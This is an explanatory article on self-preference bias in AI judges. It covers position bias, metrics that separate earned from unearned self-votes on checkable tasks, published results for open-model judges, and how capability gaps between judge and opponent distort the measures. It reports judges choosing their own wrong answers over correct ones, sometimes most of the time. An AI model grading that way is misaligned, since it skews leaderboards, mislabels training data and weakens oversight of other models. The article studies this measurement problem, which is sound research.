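# Legitimate and illegitimate self-preference in AI judges, and how to control for capability gaps

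## Why a judge that votes for itself may be right

An AI judge is a large language model that grades text, usually from another language model. It reads a question and one or more responses and returns a score or a preference. Developers turned to AI judges because human graders are slow and expensive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) paid annotators, most of them graduate students, about $35 an hour to compare chatbot answers, and had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, compare the same answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the annotators 85% of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another 81% of the time.

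Many benchmarks used to rank models now rely on AI judges. In June 2023, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* published GPT-4's grades on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, beside the results of public voting. More recently, *ActReview* (2026) trains a model to write peer reviews of scientific papers and has GPT-5.4 compare them with reviews from rival systems, counting a win as 1, a tie as a half and a loss as 0.

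Judges also supply rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model produces several answers to the same question and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. *AudioRSI* (2026), a method for models that reason about sound, uses a copy of the model being trained as the judge. The copy compares each candidate line of reasoning with every other candidate, and the reward combines the average result with a check of the final answer.

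AI judges are also used for oversight, where one model checks another's work because people lack the time or expertise. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), for instance, judge models decided between two models that argued for opposite answers.

### One comparison, step by step

Most research on self-preference uses pairwise comparison. The judge is told to be impartial and to weigh factors such as accuracy, relevance and depth. It then receives the question and two responses, labeled "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", with no indication of which model wrote which. It writes a short explanation and ends with a verdict of A, B or a tie.

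Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare two responses to a question about business etiquette in Japan, one from GPT-3.5 and the other from Vicuna-13B, a small open model. When the GPT-3.5 response came first, GPT-4 preferred it and called it more detailed. After the researchers swapped the order, GPT-4 preferred the Vicuna response and called that one more detailed.

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. To measure it, Zheng and colleagues generated two similar answers to each question with GPT-3.5 and showed each pair to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1, an early model from Anthropic, in only 24%. The test is hard, since even people can struggle to tell such answers apart. When GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, it gave the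 same verdict in both orders in 98.8% of cases, but this fell to 67.5% when it compared GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1, a closer rival. Position bias is therefore worst when the two models are about equally good, and a researcher would want such pairings for a fair test of self-preference.

The usual remedy is to run every comparison twice, once in each order, and combine the verdicts. Because the order is swapped, an "A" in the first run and a "B" in the second are votes for the same response. Zheng and colleagues declare a win only if a response wins in both orders. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also counts a win in one order and a tie in the other as a win.

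| First run | Second run, order swapped | Zheng and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own response | Own response | Own response | Own response |
| Own response | Tie | Tie | Own response |
| Own response | Opponent's response | Tie | Tie |

The middle row matters when comparing results across papers, because the same raw verdicts can yield more self-votes under one rule than under the other. A third approach uses probabilities instead of whole votes. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, take the probability that the judge assigns to each option and average it over the two orders. A judge that gives its own response a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second ends up at 0.6. They had good reason to use probabilities, because on news summaries GPT-4 reversed its choice after a swap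 in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2, a small open model from Meta, in 89%.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) slightly overstated the case in describing position bias as relatively easy to deal with by swapping the order of the answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested swapping on a set of deliberately misleading comparisons and found that it lowered three judges' accuracy by 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points. Even where swapping works, it removes only the effect of position. The judge's own text appears once in each position, so any preference for that text remains in both runs.

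### The first reports

Zheng and colleagues were among the first to test whether AI judges favour their own answers, a tendency they called "self-enhancement bias", after a term from social psychology. They compared each model's win rate under an AI judge with its win rate under human judges. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers concluded that they could not tell whether the bias existed, since their data were limited and the differences small. They also saw no easy way to run a controlled experiment, because rewriting a response in another model's style is likely to change its quality too.

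Other papers reported self-preference less cautiously. *InspectorRAGet* (2024) reanalyzed the same published votes, found that GPT-4 seemed to prefer its own model's responses, and recommended telling stakeholders about a "slight bias". *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (2023) reported that automatic scorers built on six language models, from BART to GPT-3, inflated the scores of summaries from their own underlying model, most noticeably when they had no reference summary. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports that newer judges, which handle images as well as text, also tend to give their own outputs higher scores.

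When a model grades its own answers, its neutrality is in doubt, and it may be grading thousands of answers that no person will read.

However, these early studies mostly used chat and summarisation, which have no answer key. Researchers could count how often a judge chose its own summary, but could not check whether that summary was better. Human opinion was the best available substitute. Panickssery and colleagues, who mainly studied whether judges recognise their own writing, collected 900 human comparisons of summaries by three models. People preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time. GPT-4 favoured its own summaries by considerably more than that, and the researchers judged its self-preference out of proportion to the real difference in quality.

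If a judge chooses its own summaries more often than human readers do, that suggests bias but doesn't prove it, because the judge may be more consistent than the readers. Suppose GPT-4's summary were slightly better in every pair, but human readers, who get tired and disagree, noticed this only 57% of the time. A judge that reliably detected the difference would correctly choose GPT-4's summary every time, and its average would look the same as a biased judge's. Chen and colleagues note that quality and bias are hard to separate in subjective tasks, so they used mathematics, factual questions and code instead.

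### Two readings of the same vote

A vote for one's own response, then, has two readings, and small invented examples show how they differ.

Suppose the question is how long a train journey takes if the train leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 17:15. The judge's own response is 2 hours 35 minutes. The opponent, the model whose response is compared with the judge's, gave 3 hours 35 minutes. The judge votes for itself, as any competent grader would have done whoever wrote the two responses, because its answer is correct.

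Suppose the question is how many days there are from 3 March to 3 May. The opponent correctly answers 61. The judge's own answer is 60, written in its usual phrasing and layout. The judge shows favouritism if it votes for its own answer but would have rejected 60 in another model's wording.

Self-preference in the broad sense includes any vote a judge casts for its own response. The vote is legitimate when that response is better and illegitimate when it is worse. Chen and colleagues, who define formal measures of both, call the illegitimate kind "harmful". *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms "recognized merit" and "unearned credit". A simple count of self-votes combines the two, so a model that beats a much weaker opponent on every question may correctly prefer itself 100% of the time and, as Roytburg and colleagues point out,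 be called a narcissist for it.

### Producing an answer and judging one

With real data, we would not know why the judge in the calendar example chose the answer 60. It may have favoured its own wording, or it may have miscounted the days both when it answered and when it graded. To separate these explanations, we have to distinguish the ability to produce a good answer from the ability to recognise one.

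The ability to solve a problem and the ability to grade answers to it often go together, but a model can have one without the other. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 a problem in which a customer buys five novels at $20, three history books at $30 and two philosophy books at $45. Asked directly, GPT-4 gave the correct total, $280. Asked to judge two wrong responses, $115 and $295, it worked out the right subtotals (100, 90 and 90) but, misled by the second response, added them up to 295 and declared that response correct. Across ten mathematics questions, each shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of 20 verdicts. This fell to 6 when the researchers told it to solve the problem before grading, and to 3 when they had it solve the problem separately and put its solution in the prompt as a reference.

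The last fix complicates the study of self-preference because it ties the verdict to the judge's own solution. This makes the judge more accurate when that solution is right, but gives it another reason to vote for its own wrong response when the solution is wrong.

Conversely, a model might fail to produce a correct answer but still recognise it in an opponent's response. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some searching, but checking that 89 times 97 equals 8,633 takes one multiplication.

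How often a judge deserves to win depends on how well it answers compared with its opponent, but a judge that is weak at judging may also fail to recognise which response is better. When a question is too hard for it, the judge may choose more or less at random, and some of those votes will go to its own wrong response. In the totals, these votes look like favouritism even if authorship had nothing to do with them. Roytburg and colleagues set out to test this possibility.

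A model's ability to judge work also doesn't necessarily improve along with its ability to produce it. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a coding agent partly on its own pairwise judgments, and every ten training steps compared 200 of those judgments with the verdicts of an outside model, Kimi K2.5. Agreement was fair for most of the run, at around 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It fell somewhat in the later stages, even as the agent kept getting better at coding. Kimi K2.5 can also be wrong, so the drop could reflect errors by either model.

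### What a wrong correction costs

Discounting a judge's votes for itself, or pushing them towards an even split, can reduce favouritism, but it can also remove votes that the judge's responses earned by being correct. Suppose that on each of 100 questions exactly one of two responses is correct, and that the judge's own is correct on 80 and the opponent's on 20. The judge votes for itself on all 80 questions where it was right and on 10 where it was wrong, so 90 of its verdicts are correct. If a correction cuts its self-votes to 50, then even if it removes all 10 unearned votes, it must also remove 30 earned ones. The judge then looks more even-handed, but only 70 of its verdicts are correct.

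Barring a model from judging any contest it takes part in avoids that arithmetic, but the strongest model available may also be the best judge, and a weaker replacement makes errors of its own.

Leaving the votes uncorrected causes a different problem. In the same example, the leaderboard shows 90 wins to 10 when the true result is 80 to 20, so the opponent loses half the wins it deserved. If a developer uses the verdicts as training data, 10 of the 100 pairs teach the new model to prefer a wrong answer. These errors all lean towards one model's habits, so collecting more data from the same judge will not average them out. Roytburg and colleagues warn that wherever an AI judge stands in for human preferences, genuine self-preference could contaminate post-training, guardrail building and the monitoring of other models.

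The risk from self-preference depends on which models' responses are being compared. In *AudioRSI* every candidate comes from the model in training, so the judge cannot treat another model unfairly, although it can still reward its own mistakes. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* makes a similar observation about debates in which one model argues both sides. The risk is greater when responses from several models compete and one of those models is also the judge, as happens on leaderboards and in mixed collections of preference data. Some developers deliberately use different judges for training and final scoring. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, takes its training rewards from small judges, such as the open model Qwen3-8B, and uses GPT-4o for the final score. But a second judge also has its own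 preferences. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that judges differ considerably in what they reward, and advises anyone collecting preference data to decide in advance which biases are acceptable for the purpose.

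## Using checkable answers to separate earned from unearned votes

Some questions have answers that a program can check. If a judge votes for its own solution to a mathematics problem, the answer key shows whether the solution earned the vote, without relying on readers' opinions about which solution is better. Chen and colleagues used such questions to test 11 judges. Roytburg and colleagues later reran the experiment and worked out how earned and unearned votes add up to a judge's overall bias.

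### Judges, opponents and tasks

The 11 judges are open models from 2024, so newer judges may behave differently. Five come from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family (3B, 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B), four from Meta's Llama 3 family (3B, 8B and two versions of 70B) and two from Google's Gemma 2 family (9B and 27B). The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

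Every judge faced the same seven opponents: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Mistral-7B, Mistral-Small, Phi-3.5-mini, and two very small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Earlier studies had often drawn judges and opponents from a single pool. In a pool of three models, the strongest judge faces two weaker opponents and the weakest faces two stronger ones, so a difference in their self-votes may come from the opponents they faced. With a fixed panel, Chen and colleagues could compare judges that had all faced the same responses.

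The panel includes small models from the same families as some judges. Chen and colleagues count a vote as self-preference only when a judge picks its own output, and they leave open whether judges also favour other models from their family. If a Llama judge does, comparing its output with Llama-3.2-1B's would understate its preference for itself.

The researchers chose three tasks:

- MATH500 contains 500 competition mathematics problems, and a script compares each final answer with the key.
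- MMLU is a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from law to physics. Chen and colleagues drew a random sample of 1,000, after preliminary runs had shown that a larger sample barely changed the results.
- MBPP+ contains short Python exercises, and a function counts as correct if it passes a set of tests.

With 11 judges and seven opponents, there are 77 pairings. Each judge saw each pair of responses in both orders, which makes 77,000 verdicts on MATH500 and 154,000 on MMLU.

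In the main experiment, Chen and colleagues prompted the judges to reply with only a single letter, A, B, or T for a tie, without writing any reasoning. They took the letter each judge scored highest as its verdict. This setup probably shows the judges at their worst, since the researchers found that harmful self-preference decreased when they let judges reason first.

An answer key also captures only part of a response's quality. On MATH500 and MMLU, the researchers asked judges which answer was better but scored their verdicts by which final answer was correct. If one solution has sound working and a slip in the last line, while the other reaches the right number by a faulty route, a judge could reasonably prefer the first, but that vote would count as an error under the key. On MMLU, the researchers also told models to guess when they couldn't work out an answer, so some of the responses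 scored as better were lucky guesses.

### Merging the two orders

Chen and colleagues combine the verdicts from the two orders by counting a win and a tie as a win, and a win and a loss as a tie. A judge that always picks the first response therefore ties every comparison, so strong position bias shows up as ties rather than self-preference. This matters when comparing small judges with large ones, since a small judge may record few self-votes just because its verdicts often cancel out. Qwen2.5-3B voted for itself on only 1.7% of MATH500 problems, even though two of its seven opponents were smaller. It may have been biased against its own answers, but more likely it rarely reached a consistent verdict.

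### Questions on which only one response is correct

Each question has four possible outcomes: both responses are correct, both are wrong, only the judge's own is correct, or only the opponent's is correct. When exactly one is correct, the question is a discordant item, and the answer key shows which response should win.

When both responses are correct, the answer key gives no basis for preferring either. The judge might vote for its own because the explanation is clearer or because the wording is familiar, and we can't determine which from the key. The same problem arises when both responses are wrong, since one may be close to the truth and the other absurd. Scoring these verdicts would have required Chen and colleagues to decide by opinion which response was better, so they count only discordant items, where exactly one response is correct, towards a judge's accuracy.

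Leaving out the other questions may well exclude the cases where favouritism is strongest. When two responses are equally good, the judge has no difference in quality to base its vote on. Votes on those questions still count towards a judge's overall rate of self-preference, but the researchers can't classify them as earned or unearned.

### Four measures

Chen and colleagues use four measures:

- **Self-preference ratio (SPR)** = votes for the judge's own response ÷ all questions.
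- **Judge accuracy** = votes for the correct response ÷ all discordant items.
- **Legitimate self-preference ratio (LSPR)** = self-votes on discordant items where the judge's own response is correct ÷ all self-votes on discordant items.
- **Harmful self-preference propensity (HSPP)** = self-votes on discordant items where the judge's own response is wrong ÷ all discordant items where the judge's own response is wrong.

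An invented example shows how they differ. A judge and an opponent answer 200 questions, of which 100 are discordant. On the other 100, the judge votes for itself 40 times. On the discordant items, it votes as follows:

| | Votes for itself | Votes for the opponent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own response correct, opponent's wrong | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Own response wrong, opponent's correct | 10 | 10 | 20 |
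| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

The SPR is 122 out of 200, or 61%. Judge accuracy is 82%, because the judge correctly chose itself 72 times and correctly chose the opponent 10 times. The LSPR is 72 out of 82, or 88%. The HSPP is 10 out of 20, or 50%.

LSPR and HSPP have different denominators, so an LSPR of 88% does not imply an HSPP of 12%. LSPR is a share of the votes that the judge gave itself, here 82. HSPP is a share of the questions where the judge was wrong and the opponent was right, here 20. The same 10 harmful votes make up 12% of the judge's self-votes and 50% of its verdicts on those questions.

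The gap between the two can be much wider. Imagine a judge that answers 97 of 100 discordant items correctly and votes for itself on all 100 without reading anything. Its LSPR is 97%, and its HSPP is 100%. A high LSPR therefore doesn't show that a judge can tell good answers from bad ones, because its own answers may just have been good most of the time.

### What Chen and colleagues found

The table gives each judge's results as percentages, averaged over the seven opponents. It includes all four measures for MATH500 and HSPP for the other two tasks.

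| Judge | SPR, MATH500 | Judge accuracy, MATH500 | LSPR, MATH500 | HSPP, MATH500 | HSPP, MMLU | HSPP, MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.9 | 52.0 | 51.8 | 32.7 | 30.1 | 44.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 | 66.9 | 76.1 | 29.5 | 48.1 | 65.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 40.6 | 78.2 | 90.5 | 39.4 | 52.2 | 67.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38.3 | 82.2 | 96.6 | 34.3 | 73.4 | 44.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 15.0 | 66.8 | 70.9 | 56.5 | 47.6 | 41.8 |
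| Gemma-2-27B | 26.5 | 71.4 | 81.2 | 63.6 | 46.9 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.7 | 54.1 | 84.0 | 57.5 | 53.7 | 46.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.5 | 82.7 | 93.5 | 56.9 | 63.6 | 47.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.9 | 73.8 | 95.2 | 59.5 | 68.4 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.3 | 90.6 | 97.7 | 71.0 | 76.0 | 50.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55.2 | 92.4 | 97.3 | 86.2 | 73.5 | 62.7 |

**Better models vote for themselves more often.** The correlation between a judge's accuracy at the task and its SPR was 0.801 on MATH500, 0.817 on MMLU and 0.771 on MBPP+, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. But the stronger judges had also earned most of their self-votes, so the correlation alone doesn't show that bias grows with ability. On MATH500, LSPR rose from 51.8% for Llama-3.2-3B to more than 97% for the two largest Qwen models. The pattern was similar on the other tasks, though the highest LSPR was lower, at 88.8% on MMLU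 (Llama-3.3-70B) and 89.6% on MBPP+ (Qwen2.5-32B). Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models prefer themselves mostly for good reason, and report that the findings carry over to LMArena, a website where people vote on chatbot answers.

**Models that are better at a task are also more accurate judges of it.** Task accuracy correlated with judge accuracy at 0.795 on MATH500, 0.708 on MMLU and 0.899 on MBPP+. These figures are imprecise because they come from only 11 judges. The usual confidence interval for the 0.708 correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.9, and judges from the same family aren't really independent data points.

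Another reason to be cautious about this correlation is that part of it follows from the design, since each judge graded contests that it had taken part in. A judge that blindly voted for itself would be right whenever its own answer was right, so its judge accuracy would rise with its task accuracy even if it had no ability to judge. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B had a judge accuracy of 92.4% but an HSPP of 86.2%, so when only the opponent was correct, it chose the opponent's answer at most about 14% of the time. Most of its judge accuracy must have come from questions that it had answered correctly itself.

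Other evidence suggests a looser connection between answering and judging. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues compared the two abilities in 11 models on 21 tasks, both across whole datasets and question by question, and found only a weak correlation. They attribute this mainly to the judges' sensitivity to the particular responses they were given. Both results can be true because a strong model may beat a weak one at answering and judging on average over hundreds of questions, even if its success in answering one question does little to predict whether it will judge that question well. Chen and colleagues also held the opponents fixed, which removes some of the variation that Lin and colleagues identify as the main cause. Task accuracy is probably a reasonable first filter for choosing a judge, as Chen and colleagues recommend, but it can't replace testing the model's verdicts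 directly.

**Strong models often vote for their own answers even when those answers are wrong.** Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer over a correct one in 86.2% of cases on MATH500 and 73.5% on MMLU. Chen and colleagues see a general pattern in which stronger models are worse at recognising their own mistakes.

The table supports this better for some families and tasks than for others. On MMLU, the pattern is clear in both the Llama and Qwen families. On MATH500, HSPP climbs steeply among the larger Qwen judges, but the four Llama judges all fall between 29.5% and 39.4%, with no clear rise from the smallest to the largest. Llama-3.3-70B judged more accurately than Gemma-2-9B and had a much lower HSPP. On MBPP+, the newer of two Llama models of the same size has an HSPP more than 23 points lower than the older one. Being a strong model doesn't seem to protect a judge from harmful self-preference,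 but the evidence that strength makes it worse is mixed.

The most striking percentages also rest on the fewest questions, because a strong model is rarely wrong when a weaker one is right. In their rerun, Roytburg and colleagues list only 20 such cases for Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500, compared with 144 for Llama-3.2-3B. Chen and colleagues add to the problem by giving all seven opponents equal weight in their average, so an opponent that beat the judge on two questions counts as much as one that beat it on 50.

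A judge that guessed at random and never declared a tie would have an HSPP of about 50%, so 0% is not the natural benchmark. Many of the figures in the table are close to 50%.

The published figures are also not fully consistent. Against Llama-3.2-1B on MATH500, Qwen2.5-3B has an LSPR of 100%, which by the definitions above means it never voted for itself when it was wrong and the opponent was right. Its HSPP for the same pairing is 72.7%, which means it usually did. Chen and colleagues may have treated ties differently in the two calculations. Comparing judges on one measure at a time is safer than calculating one measure from another.

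### How often and how stubbornly

HSPP measures how often a judge votes for itself when it deserves to lose, but the harm also depends on how often it deserves to lose. If Qwen2.5-72B deserved to lose 3 out of 100 discordant items and Llama-3.2-3B deserved to lose 40, then at their MATH500 propensities of 86% and 33%, Qwen would give itself about 2.6 unearned votes and Llama about 13. Qwen would therefore do about a fifth of the harm despite its higher propensity.

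Chen and colleagues make a similar point when they recommend larger judges. A larger model gets fewer questions wrong, so it has fewer opportunities to vote for a wrong answer of its own, even if it does so in a larger share of those cases. They also suggest assigning human reviewers to the kinds of task a judge is known to struggle with, instead of spreading them evenly. This could save a lot of work on a very large set of verdicts, but it requires knowing in advance where the judge is weak. That is hardest to establish in advanced mathematics or programming, where people most want an AI judge because checking the answers themselves is difficult.

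### Adding earned and unearned votes together

Roytburg and colleagues bring these quantities into one equation. Like Panickssery and colleagues, they use probabilities instead of whole votes. They define five terms:

- **SP** is the average probability that the judge gives to its own response.
- **Acc** is the share of questions on which the judge's own response really is better. It measures how well the judge answers, and should not be confused with judge accuracy, which measures how well it grades.
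- **LSP**, the legitimate self-preference rate, is the average probability that the judge gives to its own response when that response is better.
- **ILSP**, the illegitimate self-preference rate, is the same average when its own response is worse.
- **Bias** is SP − Acc, or how far the judge's support for itself exceeds what it deserved.

The equation takes three lines to derive. First, we split SP into the questions that the judge deserved to win and those that it deserved to lose. Then we subtract Acc, and finally we collect the two terms that contain Acc on its own and Acc × LSP:

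SP = Acc × LSP + (1 − Acc) × ILSP

Bias = Acc × LSP + (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc

Bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)

The first term in the last line is the credit the judge gave itself without earning it. The second is the credit it earned but did not give itself, which Roytburg and colleagues call "unrecognized merit".

The equation assumes that one response is better on every question. When both models answer a question correctly, the judge's response is no better than the opponent's, so the equation would count the question as a loss for the judge and treat any support for its own response as unearned. With an answer key, it therefore makes sense to apply the equation only to discordant items, where exactly one model answered correctly.

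In the earlier example, the judge deserved to win 80 of the 100 discordant items, so Acc is 0.8. It chose itself on 72 of those 80, so LSP is 0.9, and on 10 of the 20 it deserved to lose, so ILSP is 0.5. The unearned credit is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 and the unrecognized merit is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so the bias is the difference, 0.02. This matches the totals, since the judge voted for itself 82 times and deserved 80 votes.

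The bias is only two percentage points, but 18 of the 100 verdicts were wrong. Suppose the judge had overlooked two more of its own correct answers, choosing itself on 70 of the 80. LSP would fall to 0.875, the unrecognized merit would rise to 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.10, and the bias would be exactly zero, the same as for a perfect judge. The judge would vote for itself 80 times and deserve 80 votes, yet 20 of its verdicts would be wrong, 10 in its own favour and 10 in the opponent's.

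If the judge overlooked even more of its own good answers, the bias would turn negative. With an LSP of 0.7 and the same ILSP, the bias would be 0.10 − 0.24 = −0.14. The judge would appear biased against its own answers even though it still chose half of its wrong ones.

In the zero-bias example, the errors balance, so a leaderboard that reports only total wins would be correct. However, training data built from the same verdicts would contain 20 mislabeled pairs in every 100. Reporting LSP and ILSP separately is therefore more informative than reporting the bias alone.

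Roytburg and colleagues focus on ILSP and treat it as the same measure as the HSPP of Chen and colleagues. The two are the same when votes are counted whole, since both describe what a judge does when its own response is worse. LSP and LSPR have similar names but different denominators. In the example, the judge deserved to win 80 questions and voted for itself on 72 of them, so LSP is 90%. It gave itself 82 votes in total, so LSPR is 72 out of 82, or 88%. For the judge that chose itself every time, LSP would be 100% and LSPR 97%.

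Even ILSP and HSPP can differ widely. For Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500, Chen and colleagues report an HSPP of 86.2%, while Roytburg and colleagues found an ILSP of 54.1% in their rerun. On MBPP+ the figures are 62.7% and 25.8%. The difference probably comes partly from how each team averaged over opponents and partly from ILSP using the judge's probabilities where HSPP counts whole votes. If a judge gives its own wrong answer a probability of 0.55 on every question, its HSPP is 100% and its ILSP is 55%. HSPP therefore doesn't distinguish a judge that slightly favours its own mistakes from one that is certain of them.

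## How a capability gap distorts the measures

Replacing a judge's opponent can change its self-preference scores a great deal, even if the judge still recognises its good answers at the same rate and votes for its bad ones at the same rate. This happens because a stronger or weaker opponent changes how often the judge deserves to win and which questions it loses. The worked examples below use invented numbers unless they name a model.

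### The raw rate grows with the gap

A flawless judge votes for the correct response when exactly one is correct and declares a tie otherwise. If such a judge answers 90% of questions correctly, its opponent answers 40% correctly, and their errors are independent, the judge alone is correct on 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of questions and votes for itself on those. If judge and opponent each answer 80% correctly, the figure is 0.8 × 0.2 = 16%. The first judge appears to favor itself more than three times as much as the second, even though each votes for itself only when it alone is correct.

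Real errors are not independent, since models tend to fail on the same hard questions. The gap matters anyway. Questions that both models get right count equally towards both accuracies, so they cancel out when we subtract one accuracy from the other:

share where only the judge is right − share where only the opponent is right = judge's accuracy − opponent's accuracy

Suppose a judge answers 90% of questions correctly and its opponent answers 40% correctly. If the judge grades without error and votes for itself only when its own answer is right and the opponent's is wrong, it will vote for itself on 50% to 60% of questions, depending on how the two models' errors overlap. The share can't exceed 60% because the opponent is wrong on only 60% of questions. If both models are 80% accurate, the range is 0% to 20%.

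Chen and colleagues found equally wide variation for a single judge, even though its own answers were the same against every opponent. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B voted for itself on 15.8% of questions against GPT-4o and 86.4% against Mistral-7B. On MMLU, its rate of voting for itself ranged from 4.3% against GPT-4o to 92.9% against Llama-3.2-1B.

The same reasoning applies to the correlation of about 0.8 between a judge's task accuracy and its rate of self-votes. Suppose 11 judges always pick the correct answer when judging, face the same seven opponents, and make errors on the task independently of those opponents. Each judge's average rate of self-votes would then equal its task accuracy multiplied by a constant (one minus the opponents' average accuracy). The correlation would be 1, so we should expect a strong correlation even from judges with no favouritism.

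Other researchers share this view of raw win rates. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, reports how often each judge picks its own answer but cautions that this rate doesn't control for answer quality. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) warns that developers may deploy a biased judge because they assume such a capable model must be objective.

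When the two responses are equally good, differences in quality can't affect the raw rate, and judges' preferences are much less uniform. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites a test by Yang and colleagues of 20 judges on pairs of equal quality, in which eight favoured their own responses and nine favoured the other model's.

### The legitimate share depends on how often the judge deserves to win

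The legitimate self-preference ratio (LSPR) is the share of a judge's self-votes on discordant items that were cast when its own answer was correct. It credits a strong judge for being right, but it also depends on the opponent.

Let p be the share of discordant items on which the judge's own response is the correct one. The judge votes for itself at the rate LSP on those items and at the rate ILSP on the rest. Its earned self-votes are then p × LSP of all discordant items, and its unearned self-votes are (1 − p) × ILSP, which gives:

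LSPR = p × LSP ÷ (p × LSP + (1 − p) × ILSP)

Now we fix the judge's behaviour at an LSP of 0.9 and an ILSP of 0.5, and change only p. The last column shows the bias as Roytburg and colleagues define it, the judge's self-votes minus the votes it deserved.

| Share of discordant items the judge deserves to win (p) | LSPR | Bias, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 31% | +38 |
| 0.50 | 64% | +20 |
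| 0.80 | 88% | +2 |
| 0.95 | 97% | −7 |

In every row, when the judge's own answer is wrong, it still chooses that answer half the time. Most of its votes for itself go to wrong answers when the opponent is strong, but nearly all go to right answers when the opponent is weak. With a weak opponent, the judge also seems slightly biased against itself.

Rewriting the formula as odds separates the two influences:

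earned self-votes ÷ unearned self-votes = (p ÷ (1 − p)) × (LSP ÷ ILSP)

The first factor depends only on who is better at the task. The second measures how well the judge tells its good answers from its bad ones, and here it is 1.8 throughout. At p = 0.95 the first factor is 19, so it far outweighs the second. Similarly, a medical screening test that gives mostly true alarms when a disease is common gives mostly false ones when it is rare, even though its accuracy hasn't changed.

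A judge that can't tell its good answers from its bad ones has equal LSP and ILSP, so its LSPR equals p. Its LSPR would therefore rise if it got better at the task, even if it got no better at judging.

In the published MATH500 results, Llama-3.2-3B has an LSPR of 51.8% and Qwen2.5-72B has one of 97.3%. The two models surely behave differently as judges, but this gap alone doesn't prove it. A judge with an LSP of 0.9 and an ILSP of 0.5 would score 51.8% if it deserved to win 37% of discordant items, and 97.3% if it deserved to win 95%.

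The effect is clear when the results are split by opponent. On MMLU, the 11 judges' LSPRs average 85% against Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest opponent, and only 28% against GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that strong models prefer themselves mostly for good reason holds for the comparisons they ran, but it depends on the opponents as well as the judge. It may not hold when the same judge compares its answers with a stronger model's.

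### The harmful rate also depends on the opponent

The harmful self-preference propensity (HSPP) looks safer because it covers only questions where the judge was wrong and the opponent right, so p drops out of the formula. If a judge chose its own wrong answers at a fixed rate, HSPP would be about the same against every opponent.

It isn't. The table shows Chen and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-72B, their strongest judge on MATH500, as percentages.

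| Opponent | LSPR, MATH500 | HSPP, MATH500 | LSPR, MMLU | HSPP, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 98.6 | 100.0 | 92.7 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 99.3 | 100.0 | 96.0 | 54.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 99.1 | 100.0 | 93.3 | 91.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.0 | 88.9 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 97.8 | 100.0 | 87.8 | 88.2 |
| Mistral-Small | 99.0 | 50.0 | 80.6 | 70.6 |
| GPT-4o | 87.2 | 53.3 | 45.0 | 20.7 |

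On MATH500, HSPP is 100% against five weaker opponents and about 50% against Mistral-Small and GPT-4o. On MMLU, it falls from 100% against Llama-3.2-1B to 20.7% against GPT-4o. The two measures can also conflict. Against GPT-4o on MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B has its lowest HSPP, which suggests little favouritism, and its lowest LSPR, which suggests a lot.

Roytburg and colleagues found a similar spread in their rerun. On MMLU, the average probability that Qwen2.5-72B gave to its own wrong answer ranged from 30.9% against GPT-4o to 99.6% against Llama-3.2-1B. On MATH500, it ranged from 21.2% against Mistral-Small to 99.6% against Mistral-7B.

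Questions on which a strong judge's answer is worse than its opponent's are scarce, especially when the opponent is weak. In the rerun, the entry for Qwen2.5-72B against Phi-3.5-mini on MATH500 is blank, presumably because too few questions qualified.

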